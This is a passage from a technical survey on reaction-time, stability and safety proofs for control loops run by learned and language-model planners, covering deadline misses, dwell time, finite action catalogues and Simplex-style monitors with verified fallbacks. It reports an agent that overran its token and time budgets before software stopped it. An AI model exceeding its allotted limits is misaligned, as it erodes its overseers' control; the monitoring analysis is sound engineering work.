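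A slow action can also delay the loop's response to the next event. If the execute stage waited for each new server to start, a turn could last 62 seconds. The next reading would then come 75 seconds after the previous one, and a surge just after the previous reading could go unanswered for 77 seconds. Moreno and colleagues avoid this by executing actions in parallel with the loop. The planner can then cut optional content while a server is still starting, as long as the shared knowledge records which actions are under way.

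The experiment used an auction website with up to three servers and a setting for how many responses included recommendations. One server could handle about 54 requests per second with recommendations and 922 without them while keeping the response time under a second. The experiment replayed traffic from the 1998 football World Cup website, with the start-up time of a server set to 60, 120, 180 or 240 seconds. One planner looked at least five periods ahead and took the start-up time into account. The other used the same queueing model and the same forecast for the next period, but ignored start-up time. The first had very few late responses at every start-up time, while the second had more as start-up time grew. Each combination of planner and start-up time was run only once, on one website, so the sizes of these differences are rough.

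*Stochastic Game Analysis and Latency Awareness for Self-Adaptation* (Cámara, Moreno and colleagues, 2014), from the same group, compares planners in the worst case by treating adaptation as a game against the environment. A news website with up to four servers plays against an opponent that chooses how many requests arrive, up to 20 in each 10-second period. A model checker finds the score, based on response time and cost, that a planner can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Planners that ignored server start-up times of 10 to 30 seconds could guarantee between 10 and 35 per cent less than planners that allowed for them. They also overestimated what they could guarantee, predicting a score of at least 124 in the longest game with the slowest servers when the true guarantee was 66.

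When the researchers added a faster action, switching to text-only pages, the planner that ignored latency never chose it because it always rated adding a server higher. A worst-case limit on reaction time therefore requires both a fast action and a planner that takes its speed into account.

Latencies also vary between executions. *Improving the Decision-Making Process of Self-Adaptive Systems by Accounting for Tactic Volatility* (2020) uses regression on past executions to predict how long each action will take. This improves planning, but a prediction is not an upper limit, so it cannot replace $L$ in a proof.

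### How many deadlines a controller can miss

Many real controllers occasionally miss deadlines. Maggio, Hamann and colleagues (2020), in *Control-System Stability Under Consecutive Deadline Misses Constraints*, report that manufacturers often aim to keep processors more than 80 per cent busy to save money. Planning for worst-case running times rarely allows this, so engineers design for average running times plus a margin. Deadline misses then tend to come in bursts during short overloads.

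An overload or a difficult input that delays one turn usually delays the next, so runs of late turns are more frequent than they would be if delays were independent. If a planner on a 15-second cycle were late on one turn in a hundred, independently each time, a run of three late turns would begin about once every six months.

Suppose the error grows by 10 per cent on each turn the controller misses and halves on each turn it acts. Together, $n$ misses and one correction multiply the error by $0.5 \times 1.1^n$. This factor is 0.97 for seven misses and 1.07 for eight, so the loop is stable if it never misses more than seven turns in a row. Systems with several state variables are harder to analyse, because the order of misses and corrections matters. Maggio and colleagues found cases that were stable when one pattern of misses repeated but unstable when the loop also had shorter runs of misses.

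Their method represents each stretch of behaviour by a matrix: a correction on its own, one miss followed by a correction, and so on up to $n$ misses followed by a correction. The *joint spectral radius* of these matrices is the fastest long-run growth any sequence of them can produce. The loop is stable exactly when this number is below 1. No algorithm can decide this in every case, but software can compute upper and lower bounds that are usually close together.

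How many deadlines in a row a loop can miss and remain stable depends on what it does when a result is late. It can hold the last command or set the command to zero, and it can kill the late calculation, let it finish and skip the next one, or let it finish while the next one waits in a queue. Maggio and colleagues compared all six combinations on an unstable test system, comparable to a self-balancing vehicle, and on a motor for electric car steering. The table gives the longest run of misses for which they could prove stability.

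| Command when late | Late calculation | Unstable system | Steering motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Kill | 1 | any number |
| Zero | Finish, skip next | 1 | 17 |
| Zero | Finish, queue next | 1 | 1 |
| Hold | Kill | 5 | 2 |
| Hold | Finish, skip next | 2 | 1 |
| Hold | Finish, queue next | 0 | 0 |

No policy is best for both the motor and the unstable system. Setting the command to zero is safe for the motor, which is stable without any control, but the unstable system needs continuing control. Killing the calculation does well in the table, but Maggio and colleagues warn that it requires cleanly rolling back whatever the calculation has already changed, which is often risky or impossible.

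The method needs a linear model of the managed system and a guaranteed limit on consecutive missed deadlines. *Stability of Linear Systems under Extended Weakly-Hard Constraints* (2021) extends the method to other patterns, such as at most two misses in any ten turns. Vreman, Cervin and Maggio (2021) add that checking stability alone is not enough, because a loop may remain stable through a burst of missed deadlines and still perform unacceptably while it recovers.

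The web service shows how different the two promises are. With steady traffic, its simple controller survives any number of killed turns, since the response time doesn't drift while the number of servers stays the same. But every missed turn adds a full period to the reaction time:

$$R_{\max}(n) = (n+1)\,T + C_M + C_A + C_P + C_E$$

A single missed deadline raises the worst-case reaction time from 17 to 32 seconds, which breaks the two-second limit. The loop stays stable no matter how many deadlines it misses.

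### When the planner decides how long to think

A small trained policy hardly changes any of this. A network with three inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and one output performs about 4,350 multiplications every turn, whatever the readings are. An ordinary processor does that in microseconds. The engineer still has to allow for other programs on the same machine, as with hand-written rules.

A language-model agent has a worst-case planning time only if both the text it generates and its tool calls are capped. If it makes at most five tool calls, generates at most 1,000 tokens (word fragments) for each at 50 tokens per second or faster, and each tool has a 10-second limit, planning takes at most $5 \times (20 + 10) = 150$ seconds. This limit depends on the generation speed, which a remote provider may not guarantee under heavy load.

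A timer is simpler. The loop gives the agent $P$ seconds and carries out a fixed default action if no plan arrives by then, so $P$ replaces $C_P$ in the formula. In the web service the other stages need 1.9 seconds, which leaves the agent about 3 seconds of the 20. If the loop drops its fixed period and starts each turn when the last one ends, the agent can have 8 seconds. That is still less than the fastest median that Kara and colleagues measured for agents, so most plans would arrive too late.

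Taking a default action when the timer runs out restores the proof, but only for that action. If the default is to do nothing, the loop can meet its limit on every turn while the queue grows. Leaving out optional content by default keeps the service within two seconds even if the agent never answers, and the agent's plans can only add to that, for example by setting the right number of servers. Some designs use a stored plan as the default, which needs a separate safety proof. It would be better still to take the default action first and let the agent plan from there, since waiting for the timer gains nothing.

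The loop also has to prevent a late plan from taking effect after the default. An abandoned agent may keep running, and its next tool call could undo or repeat the default. This resembles the queue policy, which failed after a single miss in both of Maggio and colleagues' systems when the loop held its last command. Withdrawing the agent's permission to act when the timer expires prevents late calls, but the agent may already have carried out part of its plan. If it has restarted one of three servers, for example, the service is in a state that neither the default nor the next plan was designed for, and often there is no clean rollback.

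### Budgets for agents that delegate

Agents may also hand work to other agents, each with its own calls and delays. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes giving every agent a contract that specifies its inputs, outputs, permitted tools, budget for resources such as tokens and calls, time limit, success criteria and stopping conditions. The contract ends as soon as the agent exhausts any one budget. An agent that delegates must divide its own budget, so the shares it hands out can never add up to more than it has.

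Time doesn't divide among helpers the way tokens do. Two helpers working in parallel can each use almost all of the remaining time, while two working one after the other have to share it. A reaction limit for a group of agents therefore depends on the order of the work as well as the budgets.

Ye and Tan tested their contracts with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash models. In one experiment, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a writer) shared a token budget on each of 50 topics. Their allotted shares never added up to more than the total, but on one topic an agent with a limit of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. The software learns how many tokens a call has used only after the call returns, so it can refuse the next call but can't interrupt the current one. Stating the limit in the instructions isn't enough, because models often exceeded tight budgets in earlier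 work that Ye and Tan cite.

The agent overran its time limits in the same way. On 50 logic puzzles, it timed out on 26 per cent with an 8-second limit, 14 per cent with 10 seconds and 10 per cent with 30 seconds. The settings with longer limits also allowed more reasoning, so the limit was not the only difference. With the 10-second limit, the mean run took 12.5 seconds, so that limit cannot serve as $P$ in the formula. The timer has to run outside the agent, and the loop has to stop waiting when the timer expires, even if the model is still generating text.

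In another experiment, one agent wrote code and a second reviewed it. Contracts cut average use from about 34,600 tokens to 3,500. The share of problems solved fell from 60 to 53 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. The agents with contracts were also limited to three attempts instead of six, so the lower limit may account for much of the reduction in tokens.

### Delay counted in steps

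The natural unit of time inside an agent is often the step, meaning one model call and its result. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes *control lag* as a conceptual measure of how reliable the harness, the software surrounding the model, is. Control lag is the number of steps between the harness detecting a problem, such as a failed tool call, and a correction reaching the model. During those steps the model keeps acting on wrong information.

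Control lag covers less than reaction time because it starts at detection, after the wait for the next reading. It is also measured in steps rather than seconds. If a harness checks tool results in the background and reports errors two steps later, and a step can take 30 seconds, the model may act on a false result for a minute. Limiting the lag in seconds therefore requires a limit on both the number of steps and the length of each step.

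Zhang and colleagues argue that a more capable model makes problems rarer but does not shorten the lag, which depends on the harness. The harness is ordinary code, so an engineer could model it as a timed automaton and prove a limit on the lag without knowing anything about the neural network inside it.

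## Stability proofs that treat the learned planner as delay, error and switching

A limit on reaction time guarantees that the loop will act, but its actions can still drive the managed system away from its target. Control engineers can prove stability by assuming limits on how late the planner answers, how wrong it is and how often it changes the rules. The hard part is showing that a particular network stays within those limits.

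### A language model above a fast loop

In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey the use of language models in networked, physical and multi-agent control systems. They argue that the model should act as a slow supervisor that sets the parameters of a fast controller, rather than issue commands itself, and that engineers should prove the fast controller stable beforehand.

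In the web service, the fast controller could be the Kubernetes scaling rule, which responds to processor load. The language model would choose the target load, say 75 per cent, and revise it about every minute. Until a new target arrives, the rule would keep using the last one. Du and Chan can then match each fault of the model to a problem that engineers have long studied in controllers connected by unreliable networks.

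| Fault of the language model | Counterpart in networked control | Effect on the web service |
|---|---|---|
| Slow answer | Delayed signal | The new target reflects old traffic |
| Failed or timed-out call | Lost packet | The last target stays in force |
| Wrong answer | Bounded disturbance | The rule aims at the wrong load until the next answer |
| Answer made of tokens | Rounded signal | The target moves in steps, such as whole per cents |
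| Irregular calls | Sampling triggered by events | The target can change at any moment |

The effect of a lost call depends on what the model controls. Suppose the model sets the target load, its provider goes down and traffic rises from 36 to 60 requests per second. The scaling rule still responds to the higher load and increases the fleet from five servers to eight. If the model set the number of servers directly, the fleet would stay at five, which can handle only 50 requests per second, and the queue would grow by 10 requests per second until the provider came back.

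According to Du and Chan, guarantees weaken as the model moves closer to the fast loop. They put LLM4PLC at the strong end because it writes code for industrial controllers offline, so engineers can verify the code before it runs. SayCan, which chooses a robot's next skill every few seconds, depends on checks at run time. RT-2 turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements and has essentially no formal guarantee.

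### Input-to-state stability

The proofs for the slow supervisor rely on *input-to-state stability*, the property that bounded disturbances cause only bounded deviations. The simple loop has this property. If something adds a disturbance $w(k)$ to the error on each turn, then

$$e(k+1) = (1-g)\,e(k) + w(k)$$

and if the disturbance never exceeds $W$ in size,

$$|e(k)| \le |1-g|^k\,|e(0)| + \frac{W}{1-|1-g|}$$

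The first term shrinks toward zero over time, leaving only the second. With $g = 0.5$, the second term is $2W$, so if the planner's mistakes shift the response time by up to 50 milliseconds per turn, the service stays within 100 milliseconds of its target in the long run. The general definition also has a term that depends on the starting point and shrinks toward zero, and another that depends on the largest disturbance so far.

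To apply this to a language model, Du and Chan write its answer as the ideal parameter plus an error $\delta$. If a small change in the parameter causes at most a proportional change in the controller's command, a bounded $\delta$ disturbs the command by a bounded amount. They conclude that if $\delta$ is bounded and the loop with ideal parameters is input-to-state stable, the loop with the model ends up within some distance of its target. That distance grows with the error bound and the time between calls.

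Du and Chan call this a "design template, not a theorem". Anyone who uses it has to prove the two conditions for a particular controller and model, and the survey found almost no one who had done this for a language model.

### Whether a language model's errors are bounded

The template requires the probability that the error $\delta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$ to be at most $\beta(\varepsilon)$, for some function $\beta$. Every random error satisfies this for some $\beta$, so the strength of the condition depends on how quickly $\beta$ falls as $\varepsilon$ grows, and Du and Chan allow it to fall slowly. Later in the survey they say that a language model's error is not yet a bounded disturbance. The models remain confident when they are wrong, so nobody can read the error rate off their output probabilities. Du and Chan regard finding such a bound as the most important open theoretical problem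 in the field.

Even a good bound of this kind would not exclude rare large errors. A supervisor that answers once a minute answers 1,440 times a day. If each answer independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being badly wrong, the chance of at least one such answer is about 13 per cent in a day and 99 per cent in a month.

An engineer can also bound the error by having ordinary code reject any answer outside a permitted range. For the web service, a range of 0 to 150 per cent would bound the answer but would be too wide. Suppose the model returns a target of 120 per cent, a load that no processor can reach. With five servers at 72 per cent, the scaling rule cuts the number to $5 \times 72/120 = 3$, too few for the traffic. Those three run at 100 per cent, which is still below the target, so the rule adds none, and the queue grows by 6 requests per second until the target changes.

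A bounded error can therefore cause an unbounded deviation. The web service is input-to-state stable only while the fleet can keep up with the traffic. A target of 95 per cent is also a mistake, but the service remains stable, with four servers and a response time of one second. With this traffic, a validator that rejects targets above 80 per cent keeps the fleet at five servers, whatever target the model proposes. The permitted range therefore has to come from an analysis of the managed system.

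The faults in the table can also combine. If the model outputs 120 per cent and its provider then goes down for ten minutes, keeping the last answer is the wrong policy because 3,600 requests pile up. Du and Chan's mapping pairs each fault with its own mathematical tool, so a user who analyses delays, lost calls and wrong answers separately will miss this case.

### Two stable rules that diverge together

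A supervisor may also switch between whole control rules, for example one for normal traffic and one for surges. Switching can make the loop diverge even when each rule is stable on its own.

TU Delft's *Modeling & Control of Hybrid Systems*, a set of course slides, has a compact example. The state consists of two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the target is zero for both. Two rules are available, each written as a matrix that turns the current state into its rate of change:

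$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 10 \\ -100 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 100 \\ -10 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Under either rule alone, the state spirals in towards the target, circling it about five times per second, and its swings shrink by almost two thirds every second. Under $A_1$ the path is a narrow oval about three times as tall as it is wide, and under $A_2$ it is a similar oval turned on its side.

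Now suppose that the planner uses $A_2$ whenever $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same sign, and $A_1$ otherwise. Starting from the point $(0, 1)$, the state follows the wide oval of $A_2$ and reaches the horizontal axis at about $(3, 0)$. There the signs begin to differ, so $A_1$ takes over, and its tall oval carries the state to about $(0, -9)$. To be exact, the distance from the target grows by a factor of

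$$10\,e^{-2\pi/\sqrt{1000}\,\cdot\,\frac12} \approx 9.05$$

every half turn, which takes a tenth of a second. After one second the state is more than a billion times as far from the target as it was at the start. The planner always picks the rule that is on the outward part of its oval. If it made the opposite choice in every quadrant, the same two rules would shrink the state elevenfold every half turn.

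*Instability in the Simplest Class of Continuous Switched Linear Systems* builds a similar example and credits a 1998 paper by Branicky for the idea. Such examples matter for learned planners because they show that a system can become unstable even when the planner answers instantly, makes no numerical errors and chooses only from rules that engineers have certified.

There are two standard ways to rule out this behaviour. The first is to find a single Lyapunov function that shrinks under every rule, which makes the loop stable no matter how the planner switches. The TU Delft slides also give the converse, that any system stable under every switching pattern has such a function. In the simple loop, the squared error works, because any gain $g$ between 0 and 2 shrinks it. $A_1$ and $A_2$ cannot share such a function, because one pattern of switching between them diverges.

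The other way, which Branicky (1993), in *Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems*, introduced as a general tool, gives each rule its own Lyapunov function. For the two matrices these can be

$$V_1 = 10x_1^2 + x_2^2 \qquad V_2 = x_1^2 + 10x_2^2$$

Each function decays exponentially at a rate of 2 per second under its own rule. At a switch, the other function takes over, and its value for the same state can be up to ten times higher. A rule must stay in force for at least $\ln 10/2 = 1.15$ seconds to offset a tenfold increase. This minimum is the *dwell time*, and for this pair it is almost the shortest that works, because a planner that switches every 1.142 seconds can still make the state grow by just under 1 per cent per switch.

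A result quoted in *Stability of bimodal planar linear switched systems* (2021) guarantees that a long enough dwell time exists for any such collection of stable linear rules, and researchers are still working on how short it can be. Engineers often use an average instead, because a fixed minimum would forbid two quick switches in an emergency. With an *average dwell time* $\tau_a$, the number of switches in any stretch of $T$ seconds may not exceed

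$$N_0 + \frac{T}{\tau_a}$$

where $N_0$ is an allowance for short bursts. The classical threshold in *Stabilizing switching signals for switched linear systems* (2013) is $\ln\mu/2\lambda_0$, where $\mu$ is the largest jump at a switch and $\lambda_0$ is the decay rate of the state. For the two matrices this again gives 1.15 seconds.

*Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) constructs a system for which a certain waiting time guarantees stability when it is the minimum time between switches, but not when it is only the average. An engineer who has tested a loop with a fixed wait of two seconds therefore can't assume it will remain stable if the wait only averages two seconds.

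### One budget for adaptation, delay and switching

An agent that runs a control loop may switch rules, adjust their parameters and take time to compute, all at once. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) gives stability conditions for this combination. It ranks agents by what they may change while running, from nothing, to parameters, to control rules, to the arrangement of components, to goals.

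Their first theorem covers an agent that adapts parameters $\theta$ and switches between rules. Each rule $p$ has a Lyapunov function $V_p(x,\theta)$ that lies between two fixed multiples of $\|x\|^2$, where $x$ is the state of the managed system. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- While the parameters stay fixed, $V_p$ decays at a rate of at least $\gamma$.
- Adapting the parameters at a speed of up to $\rho$ adds at most $L_\theta\rho V_p$ to the rate of change.
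- A switch multiplies the value by at most $\nu$.

The proof is short. Between switches, the first two assumptions give

$$\dot V \le -(\gamma - L_\theta\rho)\,V$$

so $V$ decays exponentially as long as adaptation is slow enough that $\gamma > L_\theta\rho$. Over a stretch of $T$ seconds with $N$ switches, the decay and the jumps together give

$$V(t+T) \le \nu^{N} e^{-(\gamma-L_\theta\rho)T}\,V(t)$$

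Replacing $N$ with its limit, $N_0 + T/\tau_a$, turns this into

$$V(t+T) \le \nu^{N_0} \exp\!\Big(\!-\Big(\gamma-L_\theta\rho-\frac{\ln\nu}{\tau_a}\Big)T\Big)\,V(t)$$

The exponent is negative, and the state returns to its target, whenever

$$\tau_a > \frac{\ln\nu}{\gamma-L_\theta\rho}$$

An agent that adapts faster must therefore switch less often. Allowing bursts of switches loosens the bound on $V$ by the factor $\nu^{N_0}$. For example, if a switch can double $V$ and the agent may make three quick switches, the bound is eight times looser.

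Eslami and Yu treat delay in the same way. They replace $V$ with a quantity that depends on the recent history of the state, and assume that a total latency of up to $\bar\tau$ reduces its decay rate from $\gamma$ to $\gamma - \beta\bar\tau$. The remaining steps are identical, so the average dwell time must exceed $\ln\nu/(\gamma-\beta\bar\tau)$. The total latency is the time the agent spends on tool calls, computing commands, adapting parameters, choosing rules, rearranging components and revising goals. The proposition assumes this effect of delay, whereas the gain limits for the simple loop follow from its equation, so applying the proposition to a real system still requires finding $\beta$.

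The second theorem puts everything together and adds a term $L_d\eta$ for gradual changes in the design, such as the goal. It also treats a change of rule ($\sigma$) separately from a rearrangement of the software ($c$):

$$\gamma - L_\theta\rho - L_d\eta - \beta\bar\tau \;>\; \frac{\ln\nu_\sigma}{\tau_\sigma} + \frac{\ln\nu_c}{\tau_c}$$

Eslami and Yu describe this as a shared stability budget, in which everything the agent does uses up some of the decay rate $\gamma$. For example, a managed system might have a decay rate of 1.0 per second. Adaptation reduces it by 0.2, design changes by 0.1, and each second of latency by another 0.1. In this example, a change of rule can double $V$, and the agent never rearranges the software.

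| Total latency | Budget left for switching | Average dwell time must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.7 | 1.0 s |
| 3 s | 0.4 | 1.7 s |
| 5 s | 0.2 | 3.5 s |
| 6 s | 0.1 | 6.9 s |
| 7 s | 0 | no certificate |

The required dwell time grows slowly with latency at first and then very quickly, so an agent that usually takes three seconds to plan but sometimes takes six needs four times the dwell time that its usual speed suggests. At seven seconds, no dwell time is long enough for the theorem to guarantee stability, though the loop might still be stable because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the agent may also rearrange the software, and this too can double $V$, the two kinds of change share the remaining stability margin. At 3 seconds of latency, each kind would then need an average of 3.5 seconds between changes.

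A slower system can tolerate a slower agent. If everything in the example happened ten times more slowly, the certificate would hold for latencies up to 70 seconds instead of 7. An agent that takes 45 seconds to plan would then need at least 28 seconds between switches.

### Enforcing the wait

A dwell time helps only if something enforces it, and Eslami and Yu suggest using *hysteresis*, where the threshold for switching to a rule differs from the threshold for switching back. The loop calculates a score, selects one rule when the score rises to $h$ and the other when it falls to $-h$, and keeps the current rule in between. If the score can change by at most $M$ per second, switches are at least $2h/M$ seconds apart. With $h = 0.2$ and $M = 0.2$, the minimum gap is two seconds.

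This argument is sound for a score that an engineer computes from the measurements by a smooth formula. It fails for a score from a language model, because the model can score one rule much higher in one call and the other much higher in the next, with almost the same measurements, so no $M$ exists. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about an older hysteresis formula, which assumes a linear system with bounded noise and a particular kind of supervisor. These assumptions have not been established for an agent, so the book uses the formula only for an order of magnitude.

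A timer needs no such assumption. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) describes a learning algorithm that selects among several controllers, giving more weight to those that have done well. The algorithm is designed to switch rarely, but because it selects at random, it can still switch twice in quick succession. A deterministic filter after the algorithm therefore holds each controller for at least $\tau$ steps, with

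$$\tau > \frac{\log\kappa}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest factor by which any controller can magnify the state before it starts to decay, and $\rho$ is the factor by which the state then shrinks on each step. The wait is long enough for the shrinkage to cancel the magnification. For the two matrices and 0.1-second steps, $\kappa$ is $\sqrt{10}$ and the filter would hold each rule for 12 steps.

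The proof covers every sequence of choices that could reach the filter, so it holds whether a language model, a faulty program or an attacker makes them. This is the most convincing way to satisfy a dwell-time condition with a learned planner, because only a few lines of code with a counter have to be correct.

The filter can slow the loop down. On the web service's 15-second cycle, a dwell time of up to 15 seconds adds no delay, since the loop cannot switch more often than that. A dwell time of two cycles can postpone a necessary switch by a full cycle, which breaks the 20-second limit just as a missed deadline does. The engineer could exempt the emergency measure of leaving out optional content from the dwell time, but would then have to count each such switch against the allowance $N_0$.

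### Checking Eslami and Yu's results

The second theorem has a flaw in its assumptions as printed. It combines the state of the managed system, the agent's memory, the parameters $\theta$ and the design variables $d$ into one long vector $\chi$, and requires that

$$\underline{\alpha}\,\|\chi\|^2 \le V_p(\chi)$$

for some positive number $\underline\alpha$. It also requires $V_p$ to decay at rate $\gamma$ while $\theta$ and $d$ are held fixed. These two requirements conflict. If $\theta$ is fixed at a value other than zero, $V_p$ can never fall below $\underline{\alpha}\|\theta\|^2$, so it cannot keep decaying by the same proportion every second. No system with parameters that can differ from zero satisfies both, and the theorem in this form applies to no adapting agent.

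The conflict disappears if $V_p$ instead lies between multiples of $\|(x,m)\|^2$, where $x$ is the state of the managed system and $m$ is the agent's memory. Every line of the proof still works. The first theorem already bounds $V_p$ by $x$ alone. The conclusion is weaker, because the state and memory return to zero but the parameters and goal may not. Something else, such as a validator, has to keep those within a bounded set.

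Two restrictions remain after the repair. All the rules, parameters and goals must share the same resting point, because $V_p$ is zero only there. The theorem therefore does not cover an agent that changes the web service's target from 500 milliseconds to one second, since that moves the resting point. A proof could treat the change as a disturbance, in the style of Du and Chan, but it would show only that the loop stays near a moving target. The memory must also return to zero, which happens with a filter that gradually forgets old measurements but not with a transcript that grows with every call.

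Eslami and Yu's simulation is also weaker evidence than it looks. It has two state variables, a delay and two stable modes, and the sign of one variable determines which mode is active. From the matrices they estimate $\gamma = 0.609$ and $\nu = 2.2$, which give a required dwell time of 1.30 seconds. They report that the simulated loop became stable at a dwell time between 1.2 and 1.35 seconds.

The two constants do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, despite the apparent agreement. The value 0.609 is the slowest decay rate of the two matrices alone, but the simulated system also has a delayed term, which remains even when the delay is zero. With this term, the slower mode decays at only 0.10 per second. Without it, 0.609 is correct, but a planner that alternates between the modes every 1.4 seconds makes the state grow by about 22 per cent with each pair of switches, even though it should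 be safe by the theorem as applied. Under steady alternation, the state stops growing only when each mode lasts about 1.6 seconds, so valid constants could not have produced a threshold of 1.30.

The first theorem's proof is correct, but Eslami and Yu estimated the constants from eigenvalues, which describe how each mode behaves alone and give little information about how much a switch can weaken stability. Anyone applying the budget should construct the functions $V_p$ and calculate $\gamma$ and $\nu$ from them, as in the example with $V_1$ and $V_2$ above.

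Another pair of runs tests the whole budget. In the stable run, the agent adapts slowly, switches every 4 seconds on average and has a delay of 0.03 seconds, for a margin of 0.217. In the unstable run, it adapts more than twenty times as fast, switches every 0.4 seconds and has a delay of 0.2 seconds, for a margin of −4.66. The state diverges, as expected. But all three settings changed at once and by a lot, so the runs cannot show which one caused the divergence or whether the predicted stability boundary is in the right place. Adaptation accounts for more than half of the total subtracted from the margin in the unstable run, yet the adapted parameter does not appear in the printed equation for the plant, so it cannot have affected the state. Eslami and Yu call the sign of the margin a reliable early indicator of instability, but a negative margin only means that the proof does not guarantee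 stability.

Eslami and Yu acknowledge that constants such as $L_\theta$ may be hard to find for a language model. They also set the ambiguity of language to zero and leave it for later work. Their theorems therefore cover delay and switching but assume that the agent never misreads anything. Du and Chan's template does cover wrong answers, but it has no theorem.

### A catalogue of permitted actions

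*Stable Agentic Control* (Prinos, Brush and colleagues, 2026) requires no measurements of the language model. Its agent configures the software that detects intrusions on a company's computers, while an attacker tries to evade it. Deterministic tools do the calculations, such as finding the best response to an attacker's strategy and updating estimates of where the attacker is. The agent can choose only from a finite catalogue of actions, and the tools enforce this limit when they return their output.

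The stability proof uses a composite Lyapunov function to show that the loop is input-to-state stable, with the attacker as the disturbance. Two corollaries extend the result to any controller and any attacker that choose from the catalogues. Lean, a programming language for computer-checkable proofs, has verified every step of the argument.

With a finite catalogue of actions, the engineer can prove stability by checking each action in turn. Suppose the web service's planner may set the gain $g$ to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 on every turn. These settings multiply the squared error by 0.56, 0.25 and 0. Whatever the planner picks, the squared error falls by at least 44 per cent, so the error itself is below 2 per cent of its starting value within 14 turns. The proof requires no knowledge of how the planner chooses. The same method can include an attacker. If each of the attacker's permitted moves adds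 at most $\delta$ to $V$, and each of the defender's moves multiplies it by at most $r < 1$, then $V$ eventually stays below any level above $\delta/(1-r)$. A largest $\delta$ and a largest $r$ are guaranteed to exist when the list of moves is finite, but not when an agent can write any command.

A finite catalogue doesn't guarantee stability, however. The planner can make the loop diverge by switching between just $A_1$ and $A_2$, even though both are stable. The actions must also shrink the same function, or the loop must enforce a dwell time between them.

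Prinos and colleagues checked the conditions on 282 attack graphs, which map the routes an intruder could take through a real company's network, and found that they held with a margin. On recorded data from attacks and defences, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 reduced the attacker's expected payoff by 59 per cent compared with a simple rule that always takes the best immediate step. The result was identical in all 40 runs, across four settings of the model's randomness. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, settled on worse defences but also stayed within the catalogue in 40 runs. The certificate covers stability but not the quality of the defences, so it holds for any planner that picks from the catalogue, including a poor one.

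The results were identical at every level of randomness, which also suggests that the tools left the model little to decide. Prinos and colleagues credit the model's randomness with creative exploration of strategies, but that is hard to reconcile with 40 identical outcomes. Comparing the system with the best-response tool running without a language model would be more informative than comparing it with the greedy rule.

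Engineers have to think of every useful action in advance and model its effects for the catalogue. The agent therefore cannot improvise when something unforeseen happens, though that ability is much of the reason for using a language model. The tools enforce the defender's catalogue by rejecting any other action, but nobody can enforce the attacker's, so the proof does not cover an intruder who uses an unknown vulnerability.

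A proof can cover infinitely many choices when the effect of each one follows from a simple formula. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) describes a controller that pursues an evading target. Its Lean-checked theorem covers every evader strategy that depends on the current state and keeps thrust under a maximum. The theorem gives a radius around the target and a step number after which the pursuer is certain to be within that radius. The proof works because the evader's thrust enters a linear equation directly, so limiting the thrust limits the disturbance. Restarting a service or editing a configuration file has no comparable equation, so a finite list is the practical choice for such actions.

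Lean greatly reduces the risk of a mistake in the reasoning. *Foundations of Machine-Checked Control Theory in Lean* (2026), which provides a library of stability results, explains that a small core program re-checks every certificate against the formal definitions, so users do not have to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proof. Lean does not check whether the assumptions are consistent, however. It would have accepted Eslami and Yu's second theorem in its original form, because the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other and any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions. To catch that kind of mistake, someone has to construct a system that meets the assumptions and have Lean check that it does.

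## Safety proofs for an unverified planner with a checked fallback

Runtime assurance lets a learned planner propose any action, instead of limiting it to a catalogue of approved ones. A trusted monitor checks each proposal and gives control to a fallback if the proposal fails the check. The safety proof covers only the monitor and the fallback, so it holds for any planner, including a badly trained one.

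### Switching before it is too late

Most designs of this kind derive from the Simplex architecture of Sha and colleagues. An *advanced controller*, here the learned planner, performs well but has no proof of safety. A *fallback controller* is simple enough for engineers to verify. A *decision module* chooses which controller acts. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (Musau, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a driving instructor's car with a second steering wheel and second brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still prevent an accident.

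The hard part is knowing when the fallback can no longer keep the system safe. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a small rover whose fallback is to brake as hard as it can. The rover's top speed $v$ is 0.8 metres per second and it brakes at $a = 1.6$ metres per second squared, so it needs $v^2/2a = 0.2$ metres to stop and must stay at least that far from any obstacle. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds, in which time the rover covers 0.08 metres at top speed.

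The decision module should check whether the fallback could still stop the rover in time from the next position, not only whether that position is allowed. Suppose the rover is heading at top speed for a wall 0.45 metres away. If the module checks only the next position, it approves three more steps, which take the rover to 0.37, 0.29 and 0.21 metres. A fourth step would end at 0.13 metres, so the module orders the rover to brake, and the rover stops one centimetre from the wall. With the correct check, the module brakes at 0.45 metres, because braking from 0.37 would stop the rover at 0.17, which is too close. The rover then stops at 0.25 metres.

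Phan and colleagues define the *recoverable region* as the largest set of states that contains no forbidden state and that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. The decision module accepts a proposal only if the next state lies in this region. An accepted proposal keeps the system in the region, and when the module refuses one, the fallback keeps it there by definition. A system that starts in the region therefore never reaches a forbidden state.

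For the web service, the equivalent of braking distance is how much the queue can grow before the fallback takes effect. Suppose the fallback leaves out optional content and always clears the queue. In the surge to 44 requests per second, the queue grows by 4 requests every second and reaches the two-second delay limit at 80 requests. If the planner's choice adds no capacity, the queue may grow by 68 requests before the loop's next action takes effect, 17 seconds after the current reading. The module must therefore refuse that choice once 12 requests are waiting, when the delay is only 0.3 seconds.

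The check is only as reliable as its prediction. Musau and colleagues protect a one-tenth-scale racing car by computing every position it could reach over a short horizon and switching to the fallback if any of them touches an obstacle. They assume that other cars keep the same speed and direction over that horizon. If an opponent swerves, the guarantee no longer holds.

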